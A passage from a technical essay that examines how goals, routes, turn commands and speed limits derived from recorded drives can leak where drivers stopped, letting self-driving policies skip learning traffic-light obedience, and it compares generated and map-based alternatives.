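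The anchor may not teach the self-play policy to obey red lights, even though the recorded drivers did, because its inputs include the endpoint but not the colour of the light. The study didn't test this, so what follows is an inference from the design. If the anchor learned to brake on an empty road when the endpoint was just before a junction, the penalty would pass this habit on to the policy. The policy would then slow down for the endpoint instead of racing to it, and it would look more lawful in recorded scenes. But if a navigator placed the goal beyond the same red light, the anchor would favour driving on.

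The human data could therefore introduce a form of the leak that plain self-play doesn't have. An anchored policy might brake at an empty junction for some goals and not for others, while a plain self-play policy has no reason to brake there, wherever the goal is.

This anchor probably gets only partial information from the leak, however, because it has no memory or clock and so can't infer how much of the recording is left. If a driver holds 12 m/s until the recording ends, the endpoint is 45 m ahead with 3.75 seconds left. It can also be 45 m ahead for a driver at the same speed who is about to brake for a red light. The anchor could distinguish these cases only by the endpoint's position on the map. That position would still carry some information, because endpoints just short of a junction probably come mostly from drivers who stopped there. The small dataset also limits what the anchor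 can learn, since 30 minutes amounts to 200 drives and only some of those would include a red light.

The 2024 version of the method probably has a clearer leak, because the recorded driver's final speed is also an input. It ran in Nocturne, whose standard scenes have no traffic lights, so the final speed would mostly reveal yielding. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a penalty for departing from human driving can make up for terms missing from the reward.

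The slower driving in 2026 could also have causes other than a leaking goal. The anchor may have learned normal human speeds, caution near junctions or how to react to visible traffic. The yielding results are more promising than any results on red lights could be, because the policy can at least observe the other cars. Swapping the goals in a fixed scene and comparing how strongly the anchor brakes would show how much the goal contributes.

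Most of the collision figures come from tests against replayed human traffic, which can't react to the car being tested. In 200 especially interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9% for plain self-play and 2.6% for self-play with a 30-minute anchor. When rule-based cars that can react replaced the recordings, the rates were 3.8% without the anchor and 2.8% with it. The anchor still helped, but less, so part of its advantage may come from fitting in with drivers who can't adjust.

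Every goal in these tests also came from the car's own recording. In scenes where the light stayed red, the car could disappear at the stop line without meeting the cross traffic. The collision rates may therefore be lower than if the car had to continue through the junction to a real destination.

### When endpoint goals are good enough

Endpoint goals are useful for research because they are easy to obtain and usually reachable. They also don't require a map of how the lanes connect, which GPUDrive didn't have.

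For a study of collision avoidance, it may not matter much why a recorded driver stopped. The policy has to steer along many kinds of road among dozens of moving vehicles, and endpoints provide many such tasks with almost no effort. Work from Nocturne to the 2025 policy has made real progress on this problem, but the policy still has limits. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed goals behind 27 vehicles in 13 hand-made scenes, the share of goals reached fell from 100% to 53.5%. Drivers in the logs rarely turned round, so the policy had hardly practised it. Another 15 minutes of training on the same scenes fixed the problem.

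Endpoints are also reasonable when the aim is to recreate a recorded scene. If a simulated car is supposed to end up where the real one did, the real car's stopping place is part of the specification. It doesn't matter that this information is unavailable on the road, because the simulated car will never have to follow a navigator. Endpoints are reasonable too for measuring how closely a policy imitates human driving once its direction is given, which is how Emerge Lab uses goals in its evaluations.

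Emerge Lab justifies the single goal position by saying that drivers usually have a high-level destination in mind. That is a good reason to give a policy a goal, but a point just before a stop line isn't a high-level destination, because the driver who stopped there was going somewhere else. A policy that has to follow the rest of the route needs to learn what to do when the light turns green.

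## Routes, commands, target points and speeds taken from the same recording

Instead of an endpoint goal, a designer can give the policy a route, a turning command or a speed limit. A navigation system could supply all three, and none of them has to contain a stopping place. But many logs don't include them, so developers compute them from the path the driver went on to take, which can bring the leak back. A computed input contains information about a traffic light if it would have been different had the light been a different color, with the same driver and destination.

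### Routes that end where the driver stopped

A route is a sequence of roads or lanes with no timing attached. In *Scenario Dreamer*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2025) present a simulator that generates its own roads and traffic. To train policies for it, they replaced the goal position in GPUDrive with a route of the lane centrelines nearest to the recorded car's path. The end of the route is still the goal. The reward for reaching it has a weight of 1, compared with penalties of 0.1 for a collision and 0.05 for straying from the route.

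The paper doesn't specify whether a route ends at the last logged position or at the end of the lane the car was in. The last logged position is more likely, because routes in the Waymo test scenes average only 55 m. Over nine seconds that is about 6 m/s, a plausible average speed for city drivers who sometimes stop.

A route cut off at the last position leaks as much as an endpoint. In the three drives at the junction described earlier, the routes would be 96, 45 and 69.6 m long. More generally, anyone who has the cut route R can read off the endpoint G, so the uncertainty about the expert's action A can't be greater with the route than with the endpoint:

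H(A | O, R) ≤ H(A | O, G)

In the junction example the right-hand side is zero, so the light remains worthless for predicting the expert.

Extending the route to the end of the last lane would only partly solve the problem. Maps usually divide lanes at junctions, so the extended route would include a lane inside the junction only if the driver had crossed the stop line. Under the earlier odds, the light would then add 0.69 bits of information instead of a full bit.

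The Scenario Dreamer experiments can't show a red-light leak, because Rowe and colleagues excluded scenes with traffic lights. They could show a problem with yielding, because a policy that had only practised routes ending where a driver stopped might struggle with the road beyond. The policy's success rate did fall from 59.8% to 38.2% when the test routes grew from 55 m to 100 m, but the extra length is enough to explain the drop. If the policy is equally likely to fail on every metre, a success rate of 59.8% over 55 m becomes 0.598^(100/55) ≈ 39% over 100 m.

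### Routes that continue past the recording

Waymo's own simulator, *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), searches the lane map for every path the car could legally take from its starting position. A path counts as on-route if it follows the same road as the recorded drive. Where the recording ends, the route continues along every possible branch instead of being cut off.

This hides the exact stopping place, but a policy that receives the whole set of branches could still infer from their number whether the driver got through the junction, and so, again, which side of the stop line the driver was on. Left, right and straight on all count as on-route if the driver stopped before the junction, but only the direction taken does if the driver got through. A policy could not infer this from a single path chosen without regard to where the driver stopped.

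*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training framework built on Waymax, has probably the clearest published description of the leak. The paper illustrates it with three recordings. One ends before a traffic signal, which reveals that the expert stopped at a red light. Another ends in the middle of a junction, where the expert was letting other vehicles pass. The third ends just short of a junction, so a policy could avoid a collision by finishing there.

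Waymo had not yet released its routes, so Charraut and colleagues reconstructed them. Their method starts from the lane nearest to the car, follows the exits from each lane and creates a separate path wherever there is a choice. It keeps the ten paths closest to the car's final recorded position. The policy receives the path that contains the expert's trajectory, as ten points spaced 5 m apart. In the junction example, these points would cover the same 50 m of road in all three drives if the method picks the path that goes straight on each time. It may not do so when the light stays red, because the recording then ends before the paths separate and doesn't show which one the driver wanted.

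The final position could also affect which ten paths the method selects. The paper doesn't specify whether closeness is measured from the nearest point on a path or from the path's end. Measuring from the end would favour paths that finish near where the driver stopped. This would show in the policy's input only if a path were shorter than the 50 m the policy normally receives.

Even with a clean route, the recorded stopping place can return in the score. Waymax measures progress as

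(d_x − d_p) / (d_q − d_p)

where d_x is the car's present distance along the route, and d_p and d_q are the distances at which the recorded drive began and ended. Suppose a tester takes the green-light drive and turns the light red. A policy that correctly stops at the line gets 45/96 = 0.47. If the recorded driver stopped at the line and the policy runs the light at 12 m/s, it gets 96/45 = 2.1. The best policy in V-Max averaged 169%, compared with 97% for the human drivers. This average is hard to interpret, because a driver who moved only a few metres makes the denominator tiny.

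### A route from a navigation map

*SD-RouteFusion* (Voloshyn, Martens and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of map found in ordinary navigation systems, which shows roads but not individual lanes. Its model predicts a car's path over the next eight seconds from a front camera, the car's recent motion and a route. The prediction is meant to support a planner, not to drive the car by itself.

To imitate a navigator, the method takes the first and last positions of the true trajectory. It finds roads within 20 m of the car, or up to 1 km away if there are none that close, and generates routes that start from them. It then selects the route closest to a straight line between the two positions, comparing each route only up to its point nearest the last position.

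The paper doesn't state whether the route given to the model also stops at that point, but the results suggest that it doesn't. Adding the route reduced the average error at eight seconds by 19%, from 5.58 m to 4.51 m. A route that ended at the true final position would have shown the model roughly how far the car went as well as its direction, so the error should have fallen much further. The improvement was larger on turns, at 28%. Over five seconds, the average error along the path rose slightly, from 0.93 m to 0.99 m. These results fit a route that shows which way the car will go but not how far.

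Building the route from the last position may still cause trouble when a driver waits. If a driver who wants to turn left spends the whole eight seconds at the line, the method has no basis for choosing a route, because the routes left, right and straight on are identical up to the line. The route therefore matches the intention of drivers who got through, but may be arbitrary for those who waited. A real navigator would show the left turn in both cases.

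### How much a position adds to a direction

In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) compared a goal that gives mostly direction with one that also gives distance. Their policy drives in Waymax and is trained to keep its position at each step close to the recorded one. It observes the road, other road users and the traffic lights. One version had no goal, another received the heading it should keep to reach a later position of the recorded driver, and the third received the driver's final recorded position.

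| Goal | Average distance from the recorded path | Drives with a collision | Drives that left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.32 m | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Heading | 1.75 m | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Final position | 0.60 m | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The heading removed a quarter of the error, and the final position removed about two thirds of the rest. Nachkov and colleagues explain that a heading helps only with steering, while a position also helps the policy decide how much to accelerate. They add that as the goal becomes more informative, the task gets closer to following a given trajectory.

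The difference between the last two rows roughly measures how much an endpoint reveals beyond direction. Lights and yielding account for only part of it, because an endpoint's position can also identify the driver's lane, and its distance reflects how fast the driver likes to go on an empty road. The experiment doesn't separate these effects or report red-light violations.

The lower collision rate is also ambiguous. If the other road users replay their recorded movements, as they do in much of this research, a car that stays within 60 cm of the recorded path will rarely hit anyone, because the recorded driver avoided them. So the policy may have learned nothing about avoiding a car that does something new.

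Changing the goal from the heading to the final position reduced the policy's distance from the recording by more than a metre, a much larger effect than the improvements the paper set out to test. Its new training method reduced this error by up to 12% compared with an earlier one. Having the policy predict 12 possible futures before each action, instead of one, reduced it by half a centimetre when the goal was the final position. Driving methods with different goals therefore can't be ranked fairly by their distance from the recording.

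### Commands and the driver who waits to turn

In Codevilla and colleagues' dataset, a command such as "left" could not reveal when the driver stopped, because it contains no distance and the driver chose it by button. In most datasets, though, a program has to work out the command afterwards.

Planners trained on nuScenes, a widely used camera dataset, often get their commands from the car's position three seconds later, as in the released code for UniAD and VAD. The command is "left" if the car ends up at least 2 m to the left of the direction it was facing, "right" if it ends up at least 2 m to the right, and "straight" otherwise. A car that stays stationary therefore gets the command "straight", even if its driver is waiting to turn left.

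This rule puts timing into the command. Suppose a driver waits at the line and then turns left along a curve with a radius of 12 m. After driving s metres, the car has moved sideways by

12 × (1 − cos(s / 12)) metres

which reaches 2 m when s is 7.0 m. At an acceleration of 2 m/s² from a standstill, this takes 2.65 seconds. The command therefore changes from "straight" to "left" about a third of a second before the car moves off. If the curve begins a few metres beyond the line, the command changes only once the car is already moving.

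In these recordings, the command "left" means that the driver is turning or about to turn. A navigator would give the same command well before the junction and keep it while the light was red. A policy that relied on the command could treat it as permission to go, because its training data would include thousands of cars waiting to turn left with the command "straight".

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, choose commands by distance instead of time. Their simulator, Gigapixel, renders simple camera views of traffic so that policies can learn from images through self-play. It finds the point on the recorded path nearest the vehicle, moves 20 m further along the path and checks whether the new point is more than 2 m to either side. On the same left turn, the command becomes "left" about 13 m before the curve begins. It stays "left" however long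 the driver waits there, as a navigator's instruction would.

The difference between the two rules shows up in the training examples:

| Situation on the same left turn | Position three seconds later | Point 20 m along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waits at the line and turns after 10 s | "Straight" until just before moving off | "Left" throughout the wait |
| Driver waits until the recording ends | "Straight" | Depends on how the program treats a short path |
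| Car never moves | "Straight" | Probably "straight" or "unknown" |

Gigapixel's rule could still leak in the last two rows of the table. If the driver is waiting at the line when the recording ends, there is no point 20 m ahead. Gigapixel has a fourth command, "unknown", for vehicles with no valid trajectory or no matching point on it. The paper doesn't specify whether this covers a path that is too short or a car that never moved. If the program uses the last available point instead, both cases get "straight".

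Suppose it does, and suppose that half the drivers in a lane want to turn left and half want to go straight on. Half of each group get through before the recording ends. Every "left" then belongs to a driver who got through. Among those with the command "straight", only a third did, because the group includes everyone who was still waiting:

P(got through | "straight") = ¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓

This leak is weaker than the one from the three-second rule, because a driver who got through may still have waited for most of the recording. It should also affect fewer drivers, since Gigapixel's scenes last 20 seconds. Using "unknown" as the command for short paths wouldn't remove the leak, because that command would also be a sign that the driver didn't get through.

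A heading has the same weakness if it points to the car's position at a fixed time in the future. When a driver is waiting to turn left, the heading points left only if the car will have entered the turn by then. It doesn't reveal a stop when the driver is going straight on, because the angle is the same whether the car stops at the line or continues.

### Speed limits taken from the driver's own speed

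Speed can reveal a stop without any position. The most direct form is the final speed in the goals of Vinitsky and colleagues. Gigapixel uses the recorded driver's highest speed, which is less revealing in most cases. It sets both the speed limit and the goal speed to

v_limit = v_goal = v_max + Δ

where v_max is the highest speed in the recording and Δ is a tolerance drawn at random between 1 and 5. The paper gives no unit for the tolerance, but metres per second would fit the rest of the simulator. Under the simulator's standard vehicle dynamics, a car physically can't exceed the limit.

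In the three drives at the junction, the driver arrives at 12 m/s and never goes faster. The limit is between 13 and 17 m/s whatever the light does, so it reveals nothing about the stop. The outcome is different for a car that is already standing at a red light when the recording begins. Suppose that its driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s² once the light changes and settles at 12 m/s:

| Light during the 20-second recording | Highest recorded speed | Simulated speed limit |
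|---|---|---|
| Turns green after 4 s | 12 m/s | 13–17 m/s |
| Turns green after 15 s | 7.5 m/s | 8.5–12.5 m/s |
| Stays red | 0 m/s | 1–5 m/s |

A car that never moved has a limit of 4 to 18 km/h on any road, depending only on how long the driver had to wait.

Rowe and colleagues don't list the speed limit among the policy's observations. At most, the policy could discover the limit by trying to accelerate and failing to get faster, so this leak is much weaker than a target speed supplied as an input. The limit could do more harm by restricting what the policy practises. Gigapixel replays the recorded lights, so a car limited to 1–5 m/s because of a red light also faces that light in the simulation. But if the recorded driver was waiting for cross traffic, which the policy now controls, those cars may behave differently and leave a gap that the waiting car can only crawl through.

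A car that never moved in the log may not get to practise even that. The policy's input contains the command rather than a goal position, but the reward still depends on a goal, which is the car's final position in the log. A vehicle has to come within a randomly set distance of it, between 2 and 12 m. A stationary car is already there, so unless the simulator treats it specially, it gets the reward at once and then repeats the scene without other vehicles, as in PufferDrive.

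V-Max also takes speed limits from the driver, though more coarsely. Charraut and colleagues report that the Waymo data contain no speed limits, so they assume 70 mph on highways and, elsewhere, the lowest usual limit (25, 35 or 45 mph) that the expert didn't exceed. The driver at 12 m/s (27 mph) gets a limit of 35 mph for all three lights. A driver who spent the recording at a red light gets 25 mph, even on a road where the legal limit is 45 mph.

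This inferred limit affects a score for obeying the speed limit and one of the three rewards the researchers tested, but it isn't an input to the policy. The score favours the human drivers, because the way the method chooses the limit almost guarantees their 99.97% compliance. Two rule-based planners obeyed the limit only 85–86% of the time, but some of their violations may have been legal driving on roads where the human was stuck in traffic.

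### Target points planned before the drive

The target points used in CARLA are also positions that a policy has to drive towards, but they are set before the drive begins. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement. Each test has a predefined route, given as a series of widely spaced positions. The expert, a program with full access to the simulation's state, follows a detailed version of this route and stops for traffic lights. The policy learns to imitate the expert from camera and other sensor data, with the next position on the route as its target point.

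A red light doesn't move these target points. If the next one is 50 m beyond the junction, it stays there whether the expert drives through on green or waits half a minute at red. The training data therefore include experts waiting at a red light with a distant goal, a combination that endpoint goals exclude. A policy can't tell from the target point whether the expert will stop, so it has to use the light.

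The policy can, however, use the target point to decide where to steer, which is the shortcut that *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* identified. Nguyen and colleagues studied the failures this causes in a later version of TransFuser, a widely used imitation model. When the target point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the policy steered sharply towards it and ignored obstacles and other traffic. When the point was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent.

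These failures occurred in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility couldn't explain them. The researchers blame two features of the design. A single point doesn't specify a manoeuvre that takes several steps, such as a lane change, so driving straight at the point becomes a shortcut. The model also added the target point only after the rest of the network had processed the scene, in a recurrent network that adjusted the path. This recurrent network had only 64 hidden units, and the target point tended to dominate it.

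The older design also predicted the car's speed without using the target point, so even if the point had contained information about a future stop, it couldn't have influenced the speed directly. In training, steering and speed matched because the expert was always on the route. But because the design predicted speed separately, a policy that had left the route could steer hard towards the target at a speed that didn't suit the turn.

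Nguyen and colleagues removed the small network and supplied the target point earlier, alongside the model's representation of the scene. They then replaced the single point with the previous, current and next target points. They measured both changes with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with every infraction.

| Design | 36 routes of about 2 km | 220 routes of about 150 m |
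|---|---|---|
| One target point, added late | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| One target point, added early | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points, added early | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Each figure is an average over three separately trained models. Adding the point earlier clearly helped on both sets of routes. The evidence that three points help is convincing only on the short routes, because the 1.4-point gain on the long ones is smaller than the variation between models. With the weaker shortcut, the policy also left its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the target.

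More points helped here because they describe the road ahead but not the expert's speed. Three positions taken from a log at fixed times would worsen the leak, because the positions get closer together when the driver brakes for a red light. A policy could then infer when the braking began as well as where the car stopped.

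## Goals that do not depend on where the driver stopped

Logs from most vehicles contain no pre-planned route like those in CARLA. A developer can reconstruct one from the recorded drive and the map, or ignore the drive and generate goals from the map alone. Either way, the developer needs a way to check that the route or goals don't depend on the lights or the other traffic.

### A test for clean goals

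Write the procedure that produces the goal as g = f(M, s₀, τ), where M is the map, s₀ is the car's position, heading and speed at the start, and τ is the recorded drive. Let τ_w be the drive that the same driver, with the same destination, would have made if the lights and the other road users had behaved in some other way w. The goal is clean if

f(M, s₀, τ_w) is the same for every w

If the procedure involves a random draw, the probability of each possible goal has to stay the same wherever the driver stopped. The endpoint fails this test because it is at 96, 45 and 69.6 m in the three drives at the junction.

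A developer can approximate how a recorded drive would have gone under a different traffic light by editing the recording. For a drive that went through a junction, the developer cuts the recording where the car reached the stop line, fills the remaining seconds with a stationary car and computes the goal again. The share of drives in which the goal changes shows how much the procedure for computing goals depends on stops.

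Goals can be correlated with traffic lights in the data even when they don't depend on where the driver stopped. Left-turn signals are often green for a shorter time, so drivers with a goal to the left may meet more red lights than drivers going straight. Checking for a correlation is therefore not a good substitute for asking whether a navigator would give the same goals, as it would here.

The test is only a minimum requirement, because a goal that never changes would also pass. Behavioural cloning also requires the goal to fit the recorded actions. If the driver went straight on and the goal lies to the left, the policy learns to ignore its goal. Choosing a goal for cloning therefore usually requires checking the log to see which way the driver went. Self-play has no recorded actions, so any reachable goal will do and the log isn't needed.

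### Extending the recording along the map

The destinations in TrafficBots are an early attempt to repair logged goals. Zhang and colleagues construct them before training, with a different rule for each kind of road user:

- For a vehicle on a lane, the procedure finds the lane that matches the last recorded position and heading. It moves to a randomly chosen successor of that lane, repeats this step several times, and uses the piece of map where it ends up as the destination.
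- A vehicle off the lanes, usually in a car park, continues in a straight line at its last recorded velocity for five seconds. The destination is the nearest piece of road edge.
- A cyclist on a cycle lane also continues at the last velocity, and the destination is the nearest piece of cycle lane.
- For pedestrians and other cyclists, the procedure extends the movement in the same way and takes the nearest piece of road edge.

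The rule for vehicles on lanes moves the goal past the stop line but fails the test. Suppose each step covers a 20 m piece of map, one piece ends at the stop line, and the procedure takes five steps straight ahead.

| Light | Last recorded position | Piece of map it falls on | Destination after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red throughout | 45 m | 25–45 m | 125–145 m |
| Red, then green after 4 s | 69.6 m | 65–85 m | 165–185 m |
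| Green throughout | 96 m | 85–105 m | 185–205 m |

All three destinations are now 100 m further on, but they still differ, so a policy could learn to associate a destination 125 m away with braking, just as it could with an endpoint at 45 m. The paper doesn't specify the number of steps or whether each step covers a 20 m piece or a whole lane. If each step covers a whole lane, the two cars that got through would probably share a destination, but the car that stopped would have one further back.

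The effect seems small in practice. In a test on pairs of interacting road users, supplying the true destinations reduced the average final error of the best prediction only from 4.51 m to 4.44 m. The random choice of successors probably hides some of the information.

A simple way to remove the difference in distance is to place the goal a fixed distance from the start of the recording, say 200 m, instead of counting steps from the end. The procedure would follow the recorded path to its end and then continue along the map. The extension would be 155 m, 130.4 m and 104 m in the three drives, so the goal would be at 200 m each time, provided the procedure takes the same branch at the junction. A navigator can easily supply a point at a fixed distance along a route.

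The rule for pedestrians works well for people who are already walking. The pedestrian discussed earlier was 5.6 m into the road when the recording ended, or 2.8 m if the gap in the traffic came two seconds later. Five more seconds of walking at 1.4 m/s adds 7 m, which puts the pedestrian at 12.6 m or 9.8 m. On a road 12 m wide, the far kerb is the nearest edge to both points, so the destination no longer depends on when the gap came.

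A pedestrian still waiting at the kerb has a velocity of zero, so the extension adds nothing, and the destination still reveals the wait because it is the kerb where the person already stands. The same happens with a cyclist waiting at a red light in a cycle lane, or a car giving way in a car park.

### Choosing a branch the driver never reached

When a recording ends before a junction, the procedure has to guess which way the driver wanted to go. Suppose a lane allows drivers to go straight on or turn left, 80% want to go straight on, and half of each group get through before the recording ends. For the half still waiting, the procedure picks a branch at random with equal probability. Of all the drivers with a goal to the left, the share who got through is

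P(got through | left) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

For goals straight ahead, the share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.25) ≈ 62%, so the goal still carries information about the wait, but only 0.07 bits. An endpoint would carry a full bit because it always shows whether the driver got through.

Drawing the branch in the proportions that drivers really choose (here 80 to 20) would eliminate even this, but those proportions are hard to measure because drivers turning left often have to wait longer. If only 25% of them get through during the recording, compared with 60% of those going straight, they make up 9% of the drivers whose choice is visible, although their true share is 20%.

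A wrong guess can also give a cloned policy a misleading example. A driver waiting at a green light for a gap in oncoming traffic to turn left might be assigned a goal straight ahead, so the training data would show someone stopping at a green light for no apparent reason. A wrong guess does less harm at a red light, because the driver would have waited whichever way they wanted to go.

Longer recordings reduce the guessing. Waymo also publishes training recordings at their full length of about 20 seconds, which TrafficBots didn't use. A developer could train on nine seconds and use the rest only to find out which branch the driver took. This would help with most short waits, but not when a car stays at the line for the whole 20 seconds. The developer could leave those examples without a goal, or exclude them when the car's behaviour depends on which way the driver intends to go.

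### Issuing goals one after another

Zhang and colleagues think the proper solution is a navigator that gives each vehicle a new goal whenever it reaches the current one. They used a single destination because running a navigator for every vehicle seemed too demanding. That is less of an obstacle now. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for training policies on simple camera views. It assigns new goals on arrival while running 20,480 road users at once.

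A sequence of goals can avoid revealing whether the expert stopped. Suppose the navigator places points every 30 m along the route in the junction example, at 30, 60, 90 and 120 m. Once the car has passed the first point, its goal is the one at 60 m, which is 15 m beyond the stop line, regardless of the light. The expert waits at the line if the light is red and drives on if it is green, but the goal is the same in both cases, so the policy has to use the light to decide whether to stop.

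At every moment, the goal depends only on the route and the car's own position, which the policy already observes, so it adds no information about how long the car will wait at the light. A car that waits gets its next goal later because it reaches the next point later.

The points have to continue past the end of the recording, or the last one shows where the driver stopped. A sequence taken from a log must therefore be extended along the map, as a single destination must, with the same guess about which branch to follow.

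A sequence also needs a rule for missed points. A car that changes lanes or steers around a parked van may pass a point without coming close enough to count as reaching it, which would leave its goal behind it. A navigator that measures progress along the route instead of distance to the point avoids this.

### Adding the route only when the policy is used

Another option is to train a model without any goal and restrict its choices afterwards. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell, 2023) turns an existing forecasting model into a planner this way.

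The model represents the map as a graph. Each node u is a short stretch of lane, and an edge from u to v means a car can move from u to v. A network gives every edge a probability π(u, v), based on the road and the surrounding traffic. The model samples many paths through the graph by following edges at random according to these probabilities, then converts each path into a trajectory with speeds.

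To follow a route, Hallgarten and colleagues change the probabilities:

π(u, v) stays as it is if the edge is on the route, and becomes 0 if it is not

They apply this mask only when the model drives. Training needs no goal, so no goal can leak where the driver stopped. The route is a set of lanes with no timing, which is what a navigator provides.

The mask also keeps the forecast of how far the car will get, which an endpoint goal discards. A path in the graph can end at any node, so the model can still predict that the car will stop before the junction. Suppose it gives a probability of 50% to stopping, 40% to going straight on and 10% to turning left, and the route goes left. If the mask keeps stopping as an option and the model rescales the remaining probabilities at each node, the probability of stopping stays at 50% and that of turning left rises to 50%.

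Filtering finished trajectories is less reliable. It would keep the paths that stop (50%) and those that turn left (10%), because both are on the route. The probability of stopping would then be 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 83%, so the car would be more likely to stop before an unusual turn than before a common one, even in the same traffic.

Hallgarten and colleagues compared several ways of adding the route in 323 junction scenes from nuPlan. They trained each version twice and measured its average distance from the human path and its closed-loop driving performance.

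| How the route enters | Average distance from the human path | Closed-loop score | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route | 2.48 m | 0.37 | 36% |
| Learned bonus for edges on the route | 2.41 m | 0.29 | 30% |
| Label on each stretch of lane | 2.15 m | 0.37 | 37% |
| Filter on finished trajectories | 1.98 m | 0.43 | 43% |
| Mask in training and in use | 2.20 m | 0.43 | 43% |
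| Mask in use only | 1.80 m | 0.46 | 47% |

Applying the mask only in use did best on all three measures. Its closed-loop advantage over the filter is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the table doesn't confirm the argument about hesitation. The comparison with labelled lanes is more informative because, in one example, the labelled version kept switching between planning to turn and planning to go straight, which the mask makes impossible.

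None of these versions drove well. A simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.75, and the best masked version covered less than half the distance the human did. Hallgarten and colleagues found that it got through junctions but drove too slowly on the road beyond. The paper lists stop lines and crossings among the model's inputs, but not traffic-light states. Even with a route that doesn't reveal where the driver stopped, the model could only infer the light's colour from what other road users did.

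The method also depends on accurate route data. Some nuPlan scenes had the correct lanes labelled as off the route, and the researchers removed those scenes from their tests. They suspect the same errors explain why masking during training made the results worse and less stable.

### Generating goals from the map

In self-play, the simulator can generate the goals. Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025, trained on synthetic maps without real-world driving data. According to *TerraZero*, Gigaflow's policy received intermediate waypoints and a measure of the distance along the route. Yin and colleagues rebuilt most of this design on top of PufferDrive. They sample goals along the lane network, because goals placed anywhere on the drivable surface would not require a car to keep to its lane. The policy receives three waypoints at a time, and episodes last 128 seconds, long enough to wait at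 a light and drive on.

*TerraZero* offers both logged and generated goals. In its random mode, which all the reported policies used, the procedure is:

1. Place each vehicle on a lane, outside signalled junctions, at low speed and clear of other vehicles.
2. Draw a distance from a fixed range and walk that far forward along the connected lanes, choosing at random wherever they divide.
3. Reject the goal if it lies behind the vehicle, and remove the vehicle if there is no suitable goal.
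4. When the vehicle arrives, generate another goal further along or stop the vehicle there, depending on the settings.

*TerraTransfer*, in its extended version of October 2026 (TerraTransfer++), uses the same simulator with goals between 20 and 100 m ahead.

These goals pass the test because the procedure uses no information about lights or other vehicles' futures. They also include the combinations that endpoint goals leave out. If goal distances are uniform between 20 and 100 m, a car 45 m from a stop line has a goal beyond the line in (100 − 45) / 80 ≈ 69% of cases, whatever the light shows. If red and green are equally likely, about a third of these approaches combine a red light with a goal beyond the line.

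Generated goals can still produce odd driving near the goal. In *TerraZero*, a vehicle reaches its goal only if it comes within a set distance of it at less than 3 m/s. This rule stops cars from racing through their goals, but it also forces them to slow below that speed at arbitrary points on the road. A car travelling at 12 m/s and braking at 1.6 m/s² would have to start braking about 42 m before the goal. If the goal is just beyond a green light, the car slows as it approaches the junction, much as a policy with a leaking goal might. Here the goal contains no information about the light, but an observer couldn't tell the two cases apart without moving the goal. Yin and colleagues avoid most of this by applying the speed condition only to final goals, so cars can drive through the waypoints in between.

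Goals in training also still differ from goals in use. For its benchmark tests, *TerraZero* adjusts how it picks goals and routes to match the lane-level goals from training. A navigator on a real car would need the same adjustment.

Trips generated by a random walk are less realistic than recorded ones. If left, straight on and right are equally likely at each junction, only 1 car in 27 goes straight on at three junctions in a row. If 80% of real drivers go straight on at each junction, about half would do so three times in a row. Generated traffic therefore contains far more turns. The extra turns are useful practice because turning across oncoming traffic is difficult, but they would distort a simulation meant to reproduce the traffic at a particular junction. A developer could reduce the problem by weighting each branch by how often recorded drivers took it. This uses the log for overall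 statistics without giving any vehicle its own recorded goal.

*TerraZero* also hides the goal from 30% of vehicles at the start of each episode, and a separate input marks it as missing. These vehicles have to keep driving sensibly along the road. Hiding some goals wouldn't make endpoint goals safe, because a policy could still rely on the endpoint whenever it is given and use the traffic light only when it is hidden. But at least some training examples would reward the policy for using the light.

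### Comparing logged and generated goals

None of these papers trains the same policy once with logged goals and once with generated ones. *TerraZero* could be used for this comparison because it has both modes, but it reports results only for generated goals. Its hybrid mode wouldn't isolate the effect of the goals, because it switches starting positions and goals together.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison uses a Waymo benchmark that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. *TerraZero* compares its policy with three self-play policies that took their starting positions and goals from logs. One was trained on reward alone, and the other two were also trained to stay close to a model of human driving. The last of these, SPACeR, uses a larger human-driving model. The figures cover only vehicles.

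| Policy | Goals in training | Realism | Collisions | Average error of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | Logged | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.73 m |
| Reward and a cloned policy | Logged | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.25 m |
| SPACeR | Logged | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.10 m |
| *TerraZero* | Generated | 0.740 | 0.6% | 6.07 m |

Generated goals don't prevent a policy from driving realistically. The table can't show that they help, because *TerraZero* also has a more detailed reward, scripted road users and randomised vehicles, any of which could explain the lower collision rate. The reported scores don't include red-light violations, so they can't measure the leak.

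Yin and colleagues tested the opposite change by training three policies on generated goals in synthetic towns, then giving them the starting positions and final waypoints of real Waymo vehicles. The policy that learned from camera views reached 86% of these goals, the one with exact information about its surroundings reached 72%, and the one without the quantities a camera can't measure directly reached 59%. All three trained on the same kind of goal, so the gap of 27 percentage points between the best and worst must come from what they observed.

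The self-play policies of Cornelisse and colleagues reached almost all of their goals in Waymo scenes, but they had trained on Waymo roads, so the lower figures in *Pictura* don't show that generated goals are worse preparation. The Waymo scenes in this test had no traffic lights, so the test didn't measure how policies respond to red lights.

In the synthetic towns, which did have traffic lights, the two policies with exact light states ran a red light in 0.9% of drives at normal traffic density, and the camera policy did so in 5.8%. These policies were penalized for running red lights, and their goals often lay beyond the stop line. The result shows that a policy can learn to stop without a hint from its goal, though there was no version with endpoint goals to compare.

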